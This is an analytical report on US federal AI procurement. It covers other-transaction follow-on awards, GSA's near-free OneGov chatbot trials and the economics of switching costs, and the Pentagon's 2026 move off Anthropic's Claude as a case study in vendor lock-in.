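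The fiscal 2026 act changed only a spelling in section 4022, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, but it widened a similar shortcut for commercial products. The department often buys these through commercial solutions openings, which are broad invitations for companies to propose ways to meet a general need. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that the department could already give some winners follow-on production contracts without competition if their products were "innovative". It can now do this for any commercial product or service if the first competition met certain conditions, though it still has to justify buying from a single source. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), a commentary for defence contractors, adds that these awards can also be OTAs, which let the two sides negotiate terms such as who owns the data. An AI company could therefore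 go from a first sale to a production contract without a second competition, even if nobody had called the first sale a prototype.

Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 changes when the watchdog POGO compared the House and Senate bills on 18 September 2026 in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The House had passed its bill 216–212, the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor, and negotiators were about to start reconciling the two. The House bill would make performance, speed and fit with military needs the criteria for prototype OTAs. It would also let portfolio acquisition executives move up to 10% of their research and testing budgets into procurement, to help successful prototypes reach production. The Senate bill would require the department to report OTAs publicly in the same way as other contracts. Rival companies and journalists would then have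 a better chance of noticing an award like REAN's, though the requirement wouldn't prevent one.

### The 2025 preference for OTAs

On 6 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum making commercial solutions openings and OTAs the default way to buy software under the department's software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for developing software quickly and updating it often. On 9 April, President Trump signed an executive order directing the department to prefer commercial products, and to prefer OTAs more generally, when it reformed its purchasing.

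The two directives make it more likely that an AI project will start under an agreement that lets officials skip the competition for production, though neither tells them to skip it. Before 2025, an OTA was an exception to the usual rules, and a programme manager who chose one might have had to explain why. Now a manager buying software under the pathway is more likely to have to explain not using one.

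Congress, too, is pressing the Pentagon to use OTAs. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill, as Field describes it, would restrict travel money until the secretary reports on the department's progress in adopting the software pathway, and the report would have to cover the use of OTAs as the default. Lawmakers in both chambers complain that the Pentagon has been too slow to use the flexible powers they have given it.

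Production made up only about a tenth of the OTA money that GAO counted for fiscal years 2021 to 2024, so a preference for OTAs doesn't necessarily lead to many production awards. But that share may understate how often prototypes lead to production, because the department can also make a follow-on award as an ordinary contract.

### Does the first competition make a second one unnecessary?

There is a good case for skipping a new competition. A company that has just built a working system for the military has shown that it can deliver one, which no written proposal can do. Making it compete again takes time and money, and it may lose to a rival that has watched the trial, learned what the customer wants and offered a slightly lower price. A start-up that expected this might never agree to build the prototype. Users would also wait months for a system they already know works.

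In the REAN case, though, the shortcut saved less time than one might expect. The prototype competition took 74 days from announcement to signed agreement. Signing the production agreement took 85 days after TRANSCOM decided that REAN had succeeded, even without a competition. A competition for a contract of that size would have taken longer than one for a $2.4 million prototype. But drafting, estimating and approving a large purchase takes time with or without a competition, and officials could probably have done some of this work while companies prepared their bids.

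The shortcut probably helps attract new suppliers, at least at first, but it helps later entrants less. If a start-up wins a five-year production award in 2026, a better start-up founded in 2027 may have nothing to bid for until 2031. New suppliers also aren't necessarily small, and Nextgov recommends the wider commercial route to "Fortune 100 titans" as well as start-ups.

The argument that the department has already held a competition is weaker, because companies competed for a much smaller job. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of winning the $2.4 million prototype contract, would make a 10% profit on it, and would have to spend $100,000 on its proposal and demonstration. Its expected profit before those costs is about $24,000, so it doesn't compete. If it knows the winner also has an even chance of a $65 million production award at the same profit rate, its expected profit rises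 to about $349,000, and competing is worthwhile. These odds and costs are invented, but they show how a competition for the small job can deter companies that would have entered one for the large job.

Oracle had an obvious interest in saying that it would have competed if it had known, but the reasoning is sound and suggests a partial remedy. If companies know that a prototype could lead to a large production award, they will compete for the prototype with that award in mind, and the first competition will provide much of the benefit of a second. Most companies in the defence business must know by now that follow-on awards are possible, but they often can't know how large a particular award is likely to be. If an announcement mentioned only "possible follow-on production", they couldn't tell from it whether to expect $10 million or $950 million.

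Even well-informed bidders would be competing before anyone knew much about the production job. Officials chose REAN for its ability to move a few unclassified applications, then ordered work on classified systems as well. During the first competition, they could have compared REAN's price with another company's, but when they negotiated the production agreement, they had only their own estimate to compare it with.

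A follow-on award without competition is easier to defend when the production job closely resembles the prototype. If an office tests a translation tool with 200 linguists and then buys it for 300, the first competition and the trial both provide good evidence for the purchase. If the office buys it for 30,000 people, including some who will use it to decide whom to detain, that evidence is much weaker. Section 4022 allows both purchases on the same two conditions, although the larger one may also need the written finding for awards above $100 million.

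The department can preserve some competition and still award a production contract without holding a new one. It could pay two companies to complete prototypes, as the Army has done for command-and-control software, and then choose between them for production. Both would have been selected competitively and finished their projects, so either could lawfully receive the award, and officials could compare two prices and two sets of results. This costs more at the start; in the REAN case, a second prototype at the original price would have added about 2% to the government's estimate for production.

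## What happens when a nearly free trial ends

A supplier can also try to win a large contract by making the trial very cheap. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each participating federal agency could use OpenAI's ChatGPT for one year for $1. Anthropic's Claude followed at $1 and Google's Gemini at 47 cents. The offers are part of OneGov, GSA's programme for negotiating software prices for the whole government. All three were due to end in 2026, so the renewals are an early test of whether AI companies charge more once agencies rely on their products.

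### Why a supplier would charge almost nothing

The economist Paul Klemperer developed the standard theory in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987). Suppose two companies sell equally good AI tools, and each tool costs $100 per user per year to provide. An agency wants a tool for two years, and changing supplier after the first year would cost it $60 per user in retraining and lost work. In year two, the rival can't charge less than $100 without losing money, so the current supplier can charge up to $160 before the agency would gain by leaving:

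highest year-two price = rival's price + switching cost

Whichever company wins the agency in year one can therefore expect a profit of $60 per user in year two. Both companies want that profit, so they undercut each other until the year-one price falls to $40. The agency pays $200 per user over the two years, which is what the service costs to provide. So a very low price followed by a high one does not prove that the supplier overcharged.

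With a switching cost of $150, competition would push the year-one price down to minus $50. A company can't easily pay an agency to take its software, but it can add free services. OpenAI's offer included training, Anthropic's included technical support for building Claude into agencies' work, and xAI's offer of its Grok model included help from its engineers. Agencies benefit from this help, but it probably also makes the tools harder to replace.

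The agency breaks even in this example only because it needs the tool anyway. Suppose instead that the tool is worth $90 per user per year to the agency, less than it costs to provide. An agency that could see both years' prices would not sign up, but at $40 the first year looks like a bargain. During that year the agency cuts the staff who used to do the work by hand, so going without a tool would now cost it $80 per user. In year two it pays $160 for something worth $90, because losing $70 is better than losing $80. Over the two years it has paid $200 for a service worth $180. The official who accepted the offer may have left by then, and someone else would have to find the money.

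In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of the research, Joseph Farrell and Klemperer conclude that fierce competition for new customers can make up for weak competition afterwards, but that more often it doesn't. One difficulty is that some companies can't afford to compete this way. Ask Sage, which helps organisations use AI, protested to GAO against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in August 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025). Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, argued among other things that the deals broke the rules on pricing commercial products. Ask Sage had its own business to protect, but the concern is reasonable, because a small company with a better product may not have the money to give it away for a year.

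### What agencies got for a dollar

GSA has given the price of Claude as both $1 per agency and $1 per user. GSA (2025) announced the deal as "$1 Per Agency", and *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, also listed the price per organisation. By late August 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed Claude at $1 per user, with no explanation of the change, while ChatGPT and Gemini were still priced per agency. An agency with 5,000 Claude users would owe either $1 or $5,000, and neither sum would deter many agencies.

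In September 2026, GSA put OneGov's total savings at about $1.68 billion. It attributed about $1.4 billion of this to AI agreements, which it said had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. GSA did not explain the calculation in its announcement, but a year earlier a spokesperson had compared the previous price of ChatGPT with the price under the new deal. The government's previous contract price was $191 per user per year, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 at that price, and would pay $1 under the new deal.

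The $1.4 billion works out at $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees, or slightly more than two ChatGPT subscriptions at the old price. GSA may have counted several products per person or used other prices. If it multiplied old prices by the number of people with access, the result greatly overstates what agencies saved. If an agency with 5,000 staff would otherwise have bought 300 subscriptions for $57,300, it saved $57,300. Multiplying the old price by all 5,000 staff would give $955,000, because it would include access for 4,700 people that the agency wouldn't have paid for.

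The user figures show how many people have access to the tools, but not how many use them regularly. A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. OpenAI counted over 1 million government employees with access to ChatGPT. Employees who have never opened an account have nothing to give up when the trial ends.

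### From a dollar a year to a bill for usage

The companies ended their trials in different ways. The current prices below come from *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), a price list that GSA updated on 25 November 2026.

| Product | Trial price | What happened in 2026 | Price in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Trial price ended on 30 September | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
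| Claude | $1 per agency, later $1 per user | One-month extension to 31 October | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extensions to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027 | $0.47 per agency |
| USAi, GSA's own platform | Free | Charges announced by early September | Platform fee plus usage costs |

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's agreement has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. The company is also waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic kept its $1 price for an extra month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then moved to a similar arrangement with no minimum purchase.

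An agency that rarely uses ChatGPT could now pay much less than it would have for subscriptions before the trial. The bill for an agency that uses it heavily is harder to predict. In *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026), an analyst at the research firm Forrester warns that a few "power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

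Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff. Each month, 950 of them use $2 worth of tokens at list price and the other 50 use $400 worth. After the 50% discount, the agency pays about $131,000 a year, and the 50 heavy users account for 91% of it. If another 50 of the staff start to use the tool as heavily, the bill rises to about $251,000. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check consumption regularly, which would catch the increase, but limits are easier to set before people have built their work around the tool.

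A trial at a flat price of $1 gives staff no reason to limit their use and managers no bill to examine. It can still help an agency forecast later costs well if someone records usage. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he expected companies to base their renewal prices on usage during the trial. That seems fair, but an agency without its own records would have to rely on the supplier's when negotiating. Claude users might also have trouble forecasting costs from the trial, because Carahsoft's terms covered only the Haiku and Sonnet models. The new discount applies across Claude models, and larger models usually cost more per token.

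Google's position is less clear. Carahsoft told customers in its guide to the offer, *Google Cloud Gemini for Government*, that they "must renew at a per user price" once the promotion ended. Google has now extended the promotion twice. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that the latest extension came two days after the previous one ran out, and that Google declined to comment. Google may want to attract agencies from rivals that have started to charge, or Google and the GSA may not have agreed on a new price. The extensions give agencies more months of almost free use, during which their exit costs may grow.

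GSA's USAi platform shows that a price can rise after a free trial even when the supplier isn't trying to make a profit. USAi lets agencies test models from several companies through one interface. Fifteen agencies were using it by April 2026 and others were on a waiting list, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). GSA planned to recover its costs from users during fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and had posted the new charges by early September, according to Will's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (2026). MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* reported that GSA was still trying to learn what return agencies got from the platform and how large a team it needed to support them.

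The same caution applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. In the two-year example, the price rises by $120, of which $60 brings it back up to cost and $60 comes from the agency's difficulty in leaving. The move from $1 to half-price tokens could be entirely a harmless return to cost, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the government's usage costs them.

### Signs of dependence and signs of competition

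Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the main danger is habit. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, she argues that agencies would have to unwind "months of institutional dependency" to switch. She accepts that the deals may not create traditional technical lock-in to one product, but says most people stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance. She said in a webinar that she would cry if she had to delete the Claude account that held her projects.

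That is plausible, though an inconvenience for one user may be a small problem for an agency. Technical connections could also make switching harder. Anthropic's offer included versions of Claude that can link to Slack, Microsoft 365 and an agency's own knowledge, and Google's included tools for building AI agents. An agency that used these features might have to rebuild its connections and agents elsewhere, while one that used only the chat window would have much less to move.

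Contract terms could make leaving easier, for instance by giving agencies the right to export their projects and agents in a format another supplier could use. GSA mentioned no such right when it announced the ChatGPT and Claude trials or the ChatGPT renewal. But announcements omit many contract terms, and OpenAI's new agreement includes GSA's AI terms and conditions. GSA also issued a general contract clause for AI purchases around the start of October 2026 (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). These documents determine whether agencies have a usable right to export their work.

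Government software offers a worrying precedent. In the early 2020s, after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft offered federal agencies a free security upgrade. ProPublica's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026) recounts the outlet's earlier investigation, which found that installing the upgrade effectively locked agencies in, because switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly. They then had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. A former Microsoft salesperson called the plan "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft said its only goal had been to answer the administration's urgent request for security help.

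This case closely fits the two-year example, but security software is probably harder to replace than a chatbot. An agency can run two chatbots side by side for months, but it can't safely leave its network unprotected while it changes supplier. The size of Microsoft's government business is weaker evidence of lock-in. Briefly's *Uncle Sam's software sprawl*, a repost of an article on federal software buying, puts the Department of Veterans Affairs' commitment to Microsoft at $4.7 billion over five years, or $940 million a year. Even if this second-hand figure is right, a very large department could spend that much because it is trapped or because it likes the products.

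There is more evidence of competition than critics of the trials might have expected. In late November 2026, a federal agency unhappy with its ChatGPT bill could choose Gemini for 47 cents, Grok for 42 cents or Perplexity for 25 cents. It owed OpenAI no minimum payment, so it could move a few teams at a time. Some OneGov agreements also make it cheaper to leave. Microsoft waives its fees for moving data out of its cloud, and Google halves some of its fees.

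OpenAI also offers its 50% discount to state, local and tribal governments, which were not eligible for the $1 deal. Federal agencies that have used ChatGPT for a year therefore get the same discount as a town that has never had a government subscription, whereas in the two-year example a captive customer pays $60 more than a new one. OpenAI could still charge agencies more by raising its list price, but private companies presumably pay that price too, and many of them could leave if it went up.

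GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in, and tells agencies that they must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes. This is only partly reassuring, because an agency that asks for quotes for ChatGPT may learn which reseller is cheapest without learning whether another model would meet its needs. Agencies couldn't even compare resellers for the $1 Claude offer, because Carahsoft was the only seller. FedScoop has also reported that the Department of Health and Human Services made a sole-source award to Anthropic, meaning one without competing bids. Such an award could reflect dependence formed during a trial, but could equally reflect a need that only Claude met.

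OpenAI and Anthropic both offered large discounts without asking for a commitment, while rivals' products stayed almost free. So far, Tillipman's prediction that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal" looks too pessimistic about price. Her worry about habit may apply more to dependence on AI in general than on one company. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency withdrew its chatbot without providing another, some staff would probably keep using chatbots anyway.

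### What usage and switching data could show

The period from October 2026 to February 2027 is a natural test of lock-in because ChatGPT costs money and Gemini costs almost nothing. Suppose an agency pays $10 per user per month for ChatGPT and its staff think Gemini is just as good. Moving on 1 October would save about $50 per user by the end of February. If the agency stays, avoiding the time and disruption of a move must be worth at least $50 per user to it, or it must expect Gemini to become expensive in March. The short extensions weaken the test because few managers would retrain thousands of people for five months of savings.

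To run this test, researchers would need each agency's monthly active users and token use by product, before and after the prices changed. They would also need to know which agencies already had several tools, how many staff hours each migration took, and whether customers left for reasons other than price. For example, Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon might drive away a customer who was happy with the price.

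These figures could also distinguish the two kinds of lock-in. If use of ChatGPT fell and use of Gemini rose by a similar amount, that would show agencies can change suppliers, though they might still be unable to manage without AI. If total use fell sharply as soon as agencies had to pay, many people had been using the tools only because they were free. Steady use of ChatGPT would be harder to interpret, since both a locked-in agency and a satisfied one would keep using it.

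USAi could help with that last problem because it offers several companies' models through one interface and has a console for tracking use. If staff move freely between models on USAi while similar staff with a direct subscription keep using one company's models, model quality can't fully explain why the subscribers stay. Their saved projects, technical connections and habits would be more likely causes.

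Agencies may struggle to provide the rest of the data. According to the article that Briefly reposted, GAO has found that no federal agency can accurately match the software it buys with what it has installed or needs. Usage-based billing should improve this for AI, because a supplier must count tokens to charge for them. The discounts on ChatGPT and Claude run out within about a month of each other, around the end of 2028, when some agencies will have used the tools for more than three years. Those renewals will be a much harder test of whether agencies can leave. An agency that keeps monthly records from now on will know which teams could move and roughly what moving them would cost.

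## How data, software and staff come to depend on one supplier

An agency that changes supplier after a trial has to repeat much of the work that made the trial useful. Retraining, for example, takes a lot of staff time but can be finished in weeks. Security approval takes far fewer people but can delay everything else for a year. The cost of switching therefore may not indicate how long it will take.

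The US military faced this kind of dependence in February 2026, when its leaders ordered staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. People who had built their work around Claude then had to find out what giving it up involved.

### Approval to run on a secure network

Security officials must approve a model for each network before military staff can use it there. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work. The company supplying the model may also need a clearance. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

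An agency can drop an approved product in a day, but the replacement needs its own approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a new system to replace an existing one could take 12 to 18 months.

If a trial includes only one supplier, only that supplier will have an approval when the trial ends. The agency may then have to spend a year or more using a product it dislikes while officials examine another. It could start getting a second product approved during the trial, but it would be paying to examine something it might never buy.

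### Data in the supplier's format

Once officials approve a product, staff start putting data into it. In the earlier example of the document-summarising tool, only the supplier's software could read the stored summaries and corrections. The agency still has the original documents, but it could lose the work its analysts have added to them.

Suppose each of the 50 analysts makes 20 corrections a day. They would make 125,000 corrections in a six-month trial of about 125 working days. If the agency couldn't export the corrections, redoing them at one a minute would take about 2,100 hours, slightly more than one person's working year. After three years of use, it would take about seven working years. If the supplier provided an export file and a description of the format, an engineer might be able to convert all the corrections in a few weeks, and three years of corrections would not take much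 longer than six months' worth.

### Rights to data and outputs

An agency may be able to read its data but have no right to use it as it wants. *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, a summary of GAO's April 2026 report on federal AI purchases, describes a case at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After signing a contract for a model that assesses disaster damage, FEMA officials discovered that they could not share the model's outputs with state and federal partners because they had not secured the rights.

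An agency in this position can buy the missing rights or pay another company to produce new outputs. If new outputs would cost $2 million, the original supplier can ask for almost that much for the rights, since nobody else can sell them. Had the agency asked for the rights while several companies were competing for the contract, one might have included them for very little.

Getting these terms right is hard even for experienced buyers. Project Maven officials held a two-day meeting on data rights for their legal, programme and contracting staff, and afterwards still felt they needed more training. A small office setting up a six-month trial would probably have less legal help than Maven did.

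An agency might also be in a hurry. Another FEMA programme used an existing contract to meet its deadlines, and accepted weaker terms on AI as a result. Those terms may be acceptable for a short trial with a few users, but if the agency later expands the trial under the same contract, they will also apply to the expanded use.

Software ownership matters as much as data ownership. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in their opinion essay *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the data company Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, the intelligence and targeting platform that came out of Project Maven, although taxpayers paid for its development. Palantir licenses the platform to the US military and its allies. The platform holds data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, along with the tools that turn the data into recommendations. To switch suppliers, the military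 would have to move the data and replace the tools without owning the software that connects them.

A buyer has the most power over a supplier's terms before it relies on the product. For its XM-30 combat vehicle, the Army received proposals for AI targeting software with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army could reject these prices and look for other arrangements fairly easily because it was still considering proposals. Refusing would have been much harder if crews had already trained with the software and the Army had removed an older targeting system to make room for it.

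### Connections, prompts and agents

During a trial, staff and contractors connect the product to other software, such as an archive, an email system or a map. They write prompts, which are instructions for the model, and combine them into workflows that carry out a series of steps automatically. They may also build agents, which use the model to choose some of the steps.

The work of rebuilding connections is usually the easiest to estimate, because engineers can list them and work out how long each would take. Adapting prompts is harder to estimate, because two models can respond quite differently to the same words. An instruction that reliably produces a short, accurate table with one model might produce three paragraphs with another. Someone has to find and correct these differences, and a small one can become a serious error when a workflow feeds one answer into the next step.

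Palantir's Maven platform came to depend on Anthropic's Claude. According to Air Force Times, the platform used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the platform. Military developers also complained that they would lose agents they had built to search through large amounts of data.

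Some programs made with an AI tool keep working without it. A program that Claude Code writes to sort files by date will still run after an agency stops using Claude, but one that sends each file to Claude for a summary will stop working. An agency that kept a list of which programs call a model, and which model they call, could estimate this part of its exit cost in an afternoon.

Models also differ in what they refuse to do. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. An agency that later switches suppliers might have to repeat this process, since the new model will have its own refusals.

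Testing a new model could easily take longer than rewriting. If an agency tries 200 examples in each of 40 workflows, and an analyst needs three minutes to judge each result, the judging takes 400 hours. A computer could do much of this checking if the agency had saved a set of examples with correct answers. Otherwise, the agency has to create that set first or switch without knowing whether the new model is as good as the old one.

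Agencies have not always kept the evidence needed to judge suppliers. Maven's early contracts included no performance measures specific to AI, according to *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, so officials could not hold suppliers to account for what they delivered each week. Officials working on automated decisions at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to write good criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical experts at that stage. An agency that can't measure its current supplier's work will have the same difficulty with a replacement, and may keep its supplier because it can't show that switching would be safe.

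### Skills and the older way of working

Staff also learn how to use a product, which takes longer than a training course. They find out which questions it answers well, which answers they need to check, and how to phrase a request. One IT contractor told Air Force Times that the Pentagon's career IT staff hated the order to remove Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

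Retraining itself takes fairly little staff time. If 2,000 people each spend four hours on a course, the agency loses 8,000 hours, or between four and five working years. They can all take the course in the same week, so it need not delay a change of supplier. Much of what they already know should also remain useful, since an analyst who has learned to check a summary against the original can do this with any company's model. Training therefore probably ties an agency to AI more than to one supplier.

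An agency that loses its older way of working can't get it back by choosing another product. In March 2026, after the order to stop using Claude, some Pentagon staff returned to tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large sets of data by hand. An official called the change wasteful, but it showed that these staff could still do the work without Claude. That put them in a better position than the agency in the earlier example, which had left its vacancies for human readers unfilled.

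In September, a US official told Vincent (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026) that his team had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it to him. He wanted to force them to learn a new skill, which is a reasonable aim. But if managers kept such a rule for five years, newer staff might never have done the whole job without AI. To reverse this, the agency would have to find people who still knew the old method, give them time to teach it, and accept slower work in the meantime.

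### Moving the military off Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year prototype agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Staff had been using Claude for about a year by then, so the agreement can't be the only source of the dependence that followed.

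*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with the same ceiling as Anthropic's. The Pentagon then had four suppliers under contract, but Anthropic's Claude was the first model it approved for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". The other three contracts were of limited use while those companies' models lacked approval for the networks where people needed them.

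The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier's restrictions could cause military operations to fail. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It considered such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights and thought AI was not yet reliable enough for that kind of warfare.

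Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and formally did so in early March under two laws. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed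 as ongoing in November.

In the August ruling, the judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier, and did not require it to go back to Claude. The judge objected to the much broader penalties. The court cases have therefore had more effect on what the government may do to a supplier it leaves than on whether it can leave.

Before the government broke with Anthropic, a senior official predicted that disentangling the military from Claude would be very painful, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that the government then allowed six months for the Pentagon and other agencies to bring in alternatives.

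The six months are a rough sign of how hard it was to stop using Claude. The military had used Claude to support operations during the conflict with Iran, and people familiar with its use told Air Force Times that the military was still using it after the designation. If officials really believed that the product endangered national security, they presumably kept it because they didn't think they could stop at once. The San Francisco judge concluded that they did not genuinely fear sabotage. If that is right, they may have kept it because they saw less urgency to stop.

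In March, some of the delay in replacing Claude came from people who did not want to stop using it. Staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, expecting the two sides to reach an agreement before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to move quickly to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back. Agencies and contractors might have replaced Claude faster if the decision had clearly been final, though the technical work could still have been difficult.

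*Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April, generals and regional commanders were calling small AI companies. In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026).

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He said the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", and the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. He also said relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not the department had fallen out with Anthropic, because any single supplier might fall behind its rivals.

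### How much the removal tells us about exit costs

Michael made his statement 195 days (about six and a half months) after the first announcement, so the Pentagon had slightly overrun its six-month deadline. But it had moved most of the work in about half the shortest time Saunders had given for certifying a replacement. If "months ago" means July or earlier, Palantir rebuilt the affected parts of Maven in about five months or less.

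Several things may explain the speed. The Pentagon already had contracts with three large competitors, all of which had a strong interest in taking over the work. The order came from the top of the department, so security officials probably gave the replacements priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Saunders may also have been describing a full certification that some of the replacements did not need.

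Michael did not define the 90% figure in the remarks that Vincent quotes, and it could refer to systems, tasks or users. If it refers to systems, the last 10% could include the hardest ones to move. Michael had also negotiated with Anthropic himself, so he had a reason to present the move as a success. But his claim about Maven was specific, and thousands of people in the military and at Palantir would have known it was false if Claude had still been running there.

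In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was "far from clear" that the military had weaned itself off Anthropic's technology, and still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Their claim that the military was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems relied on two articles from March, about six months before Michael's statement. Those articles are good evidence that the move was difficult at the start, but weak evidence of where it stood in October. The doubt about whether the replacements are adequate is more serious, because a department could move all its work on time and still do that work less well.

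Users disagree about which model is best. In March, the IT contractor who spoke to Air Force Times called Claude the best and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed in between, so both could be right. Another official said that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. But he blamed this on the limits of the government's chatbot platform, where he could not build agents or connect the model to his inbox, so his comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

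Losing a supplier can also mean losing a capability that no other supplier offers. In June, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Around the same time, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the most advanced AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defences against them. In its August ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. The Pentagon may have found Anthropic harder to do without for such uses than the 90% figure suggests.

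The removal shows fairly well how long it took to change supplier and provides a few examples of lost work, but it shows much less about the financial cost. A full estimate would include the staff hours spent on rewriting and testing, the charges from Palantir and other contractors for rebuilding their software, and the value of whatever people could not do in the meantime. The $200 million ceiling on Anthropic's agreement doesn't measure any of these.

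An ordinary agency may not be able to leave in the same seven months. A civilian office with an unclassified chatbot would probably face quicker security checks than the Pentagon did. But it would be less likely to have a cabinet secretary forcing the change, three competitors under contract or a programme important enough for suppliers to rebuild their software quickly.

### Changing supplier while using more AI

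The Pentagon replaced its supplier within months but did not reduce its use of this kind of AI. The six-month period was for finding other models. Commanders who called small companies in April were looking for another AI supplier, and the department's leaders responded to their dependence on one company by bringing in several.

Use also spread outside classified systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI models in everyday work, had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to the portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon did not move these users from Claude. Its dispute with Anthropic grew out of talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and many of the portal's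 users had probably never used Claude at work.

Replacing Claude in Maven tested vendor lock-in only at the level of the model. Palantir still owned the platform and kept the data, screens and connections in place, which probably made the change much easier for Maven's users. Replacing Palantir would involve all of these at once, and the speed of the model change doesn't show how long that would take. An agency could have several models to choose from and still depend completely on the company that supplies the platform.

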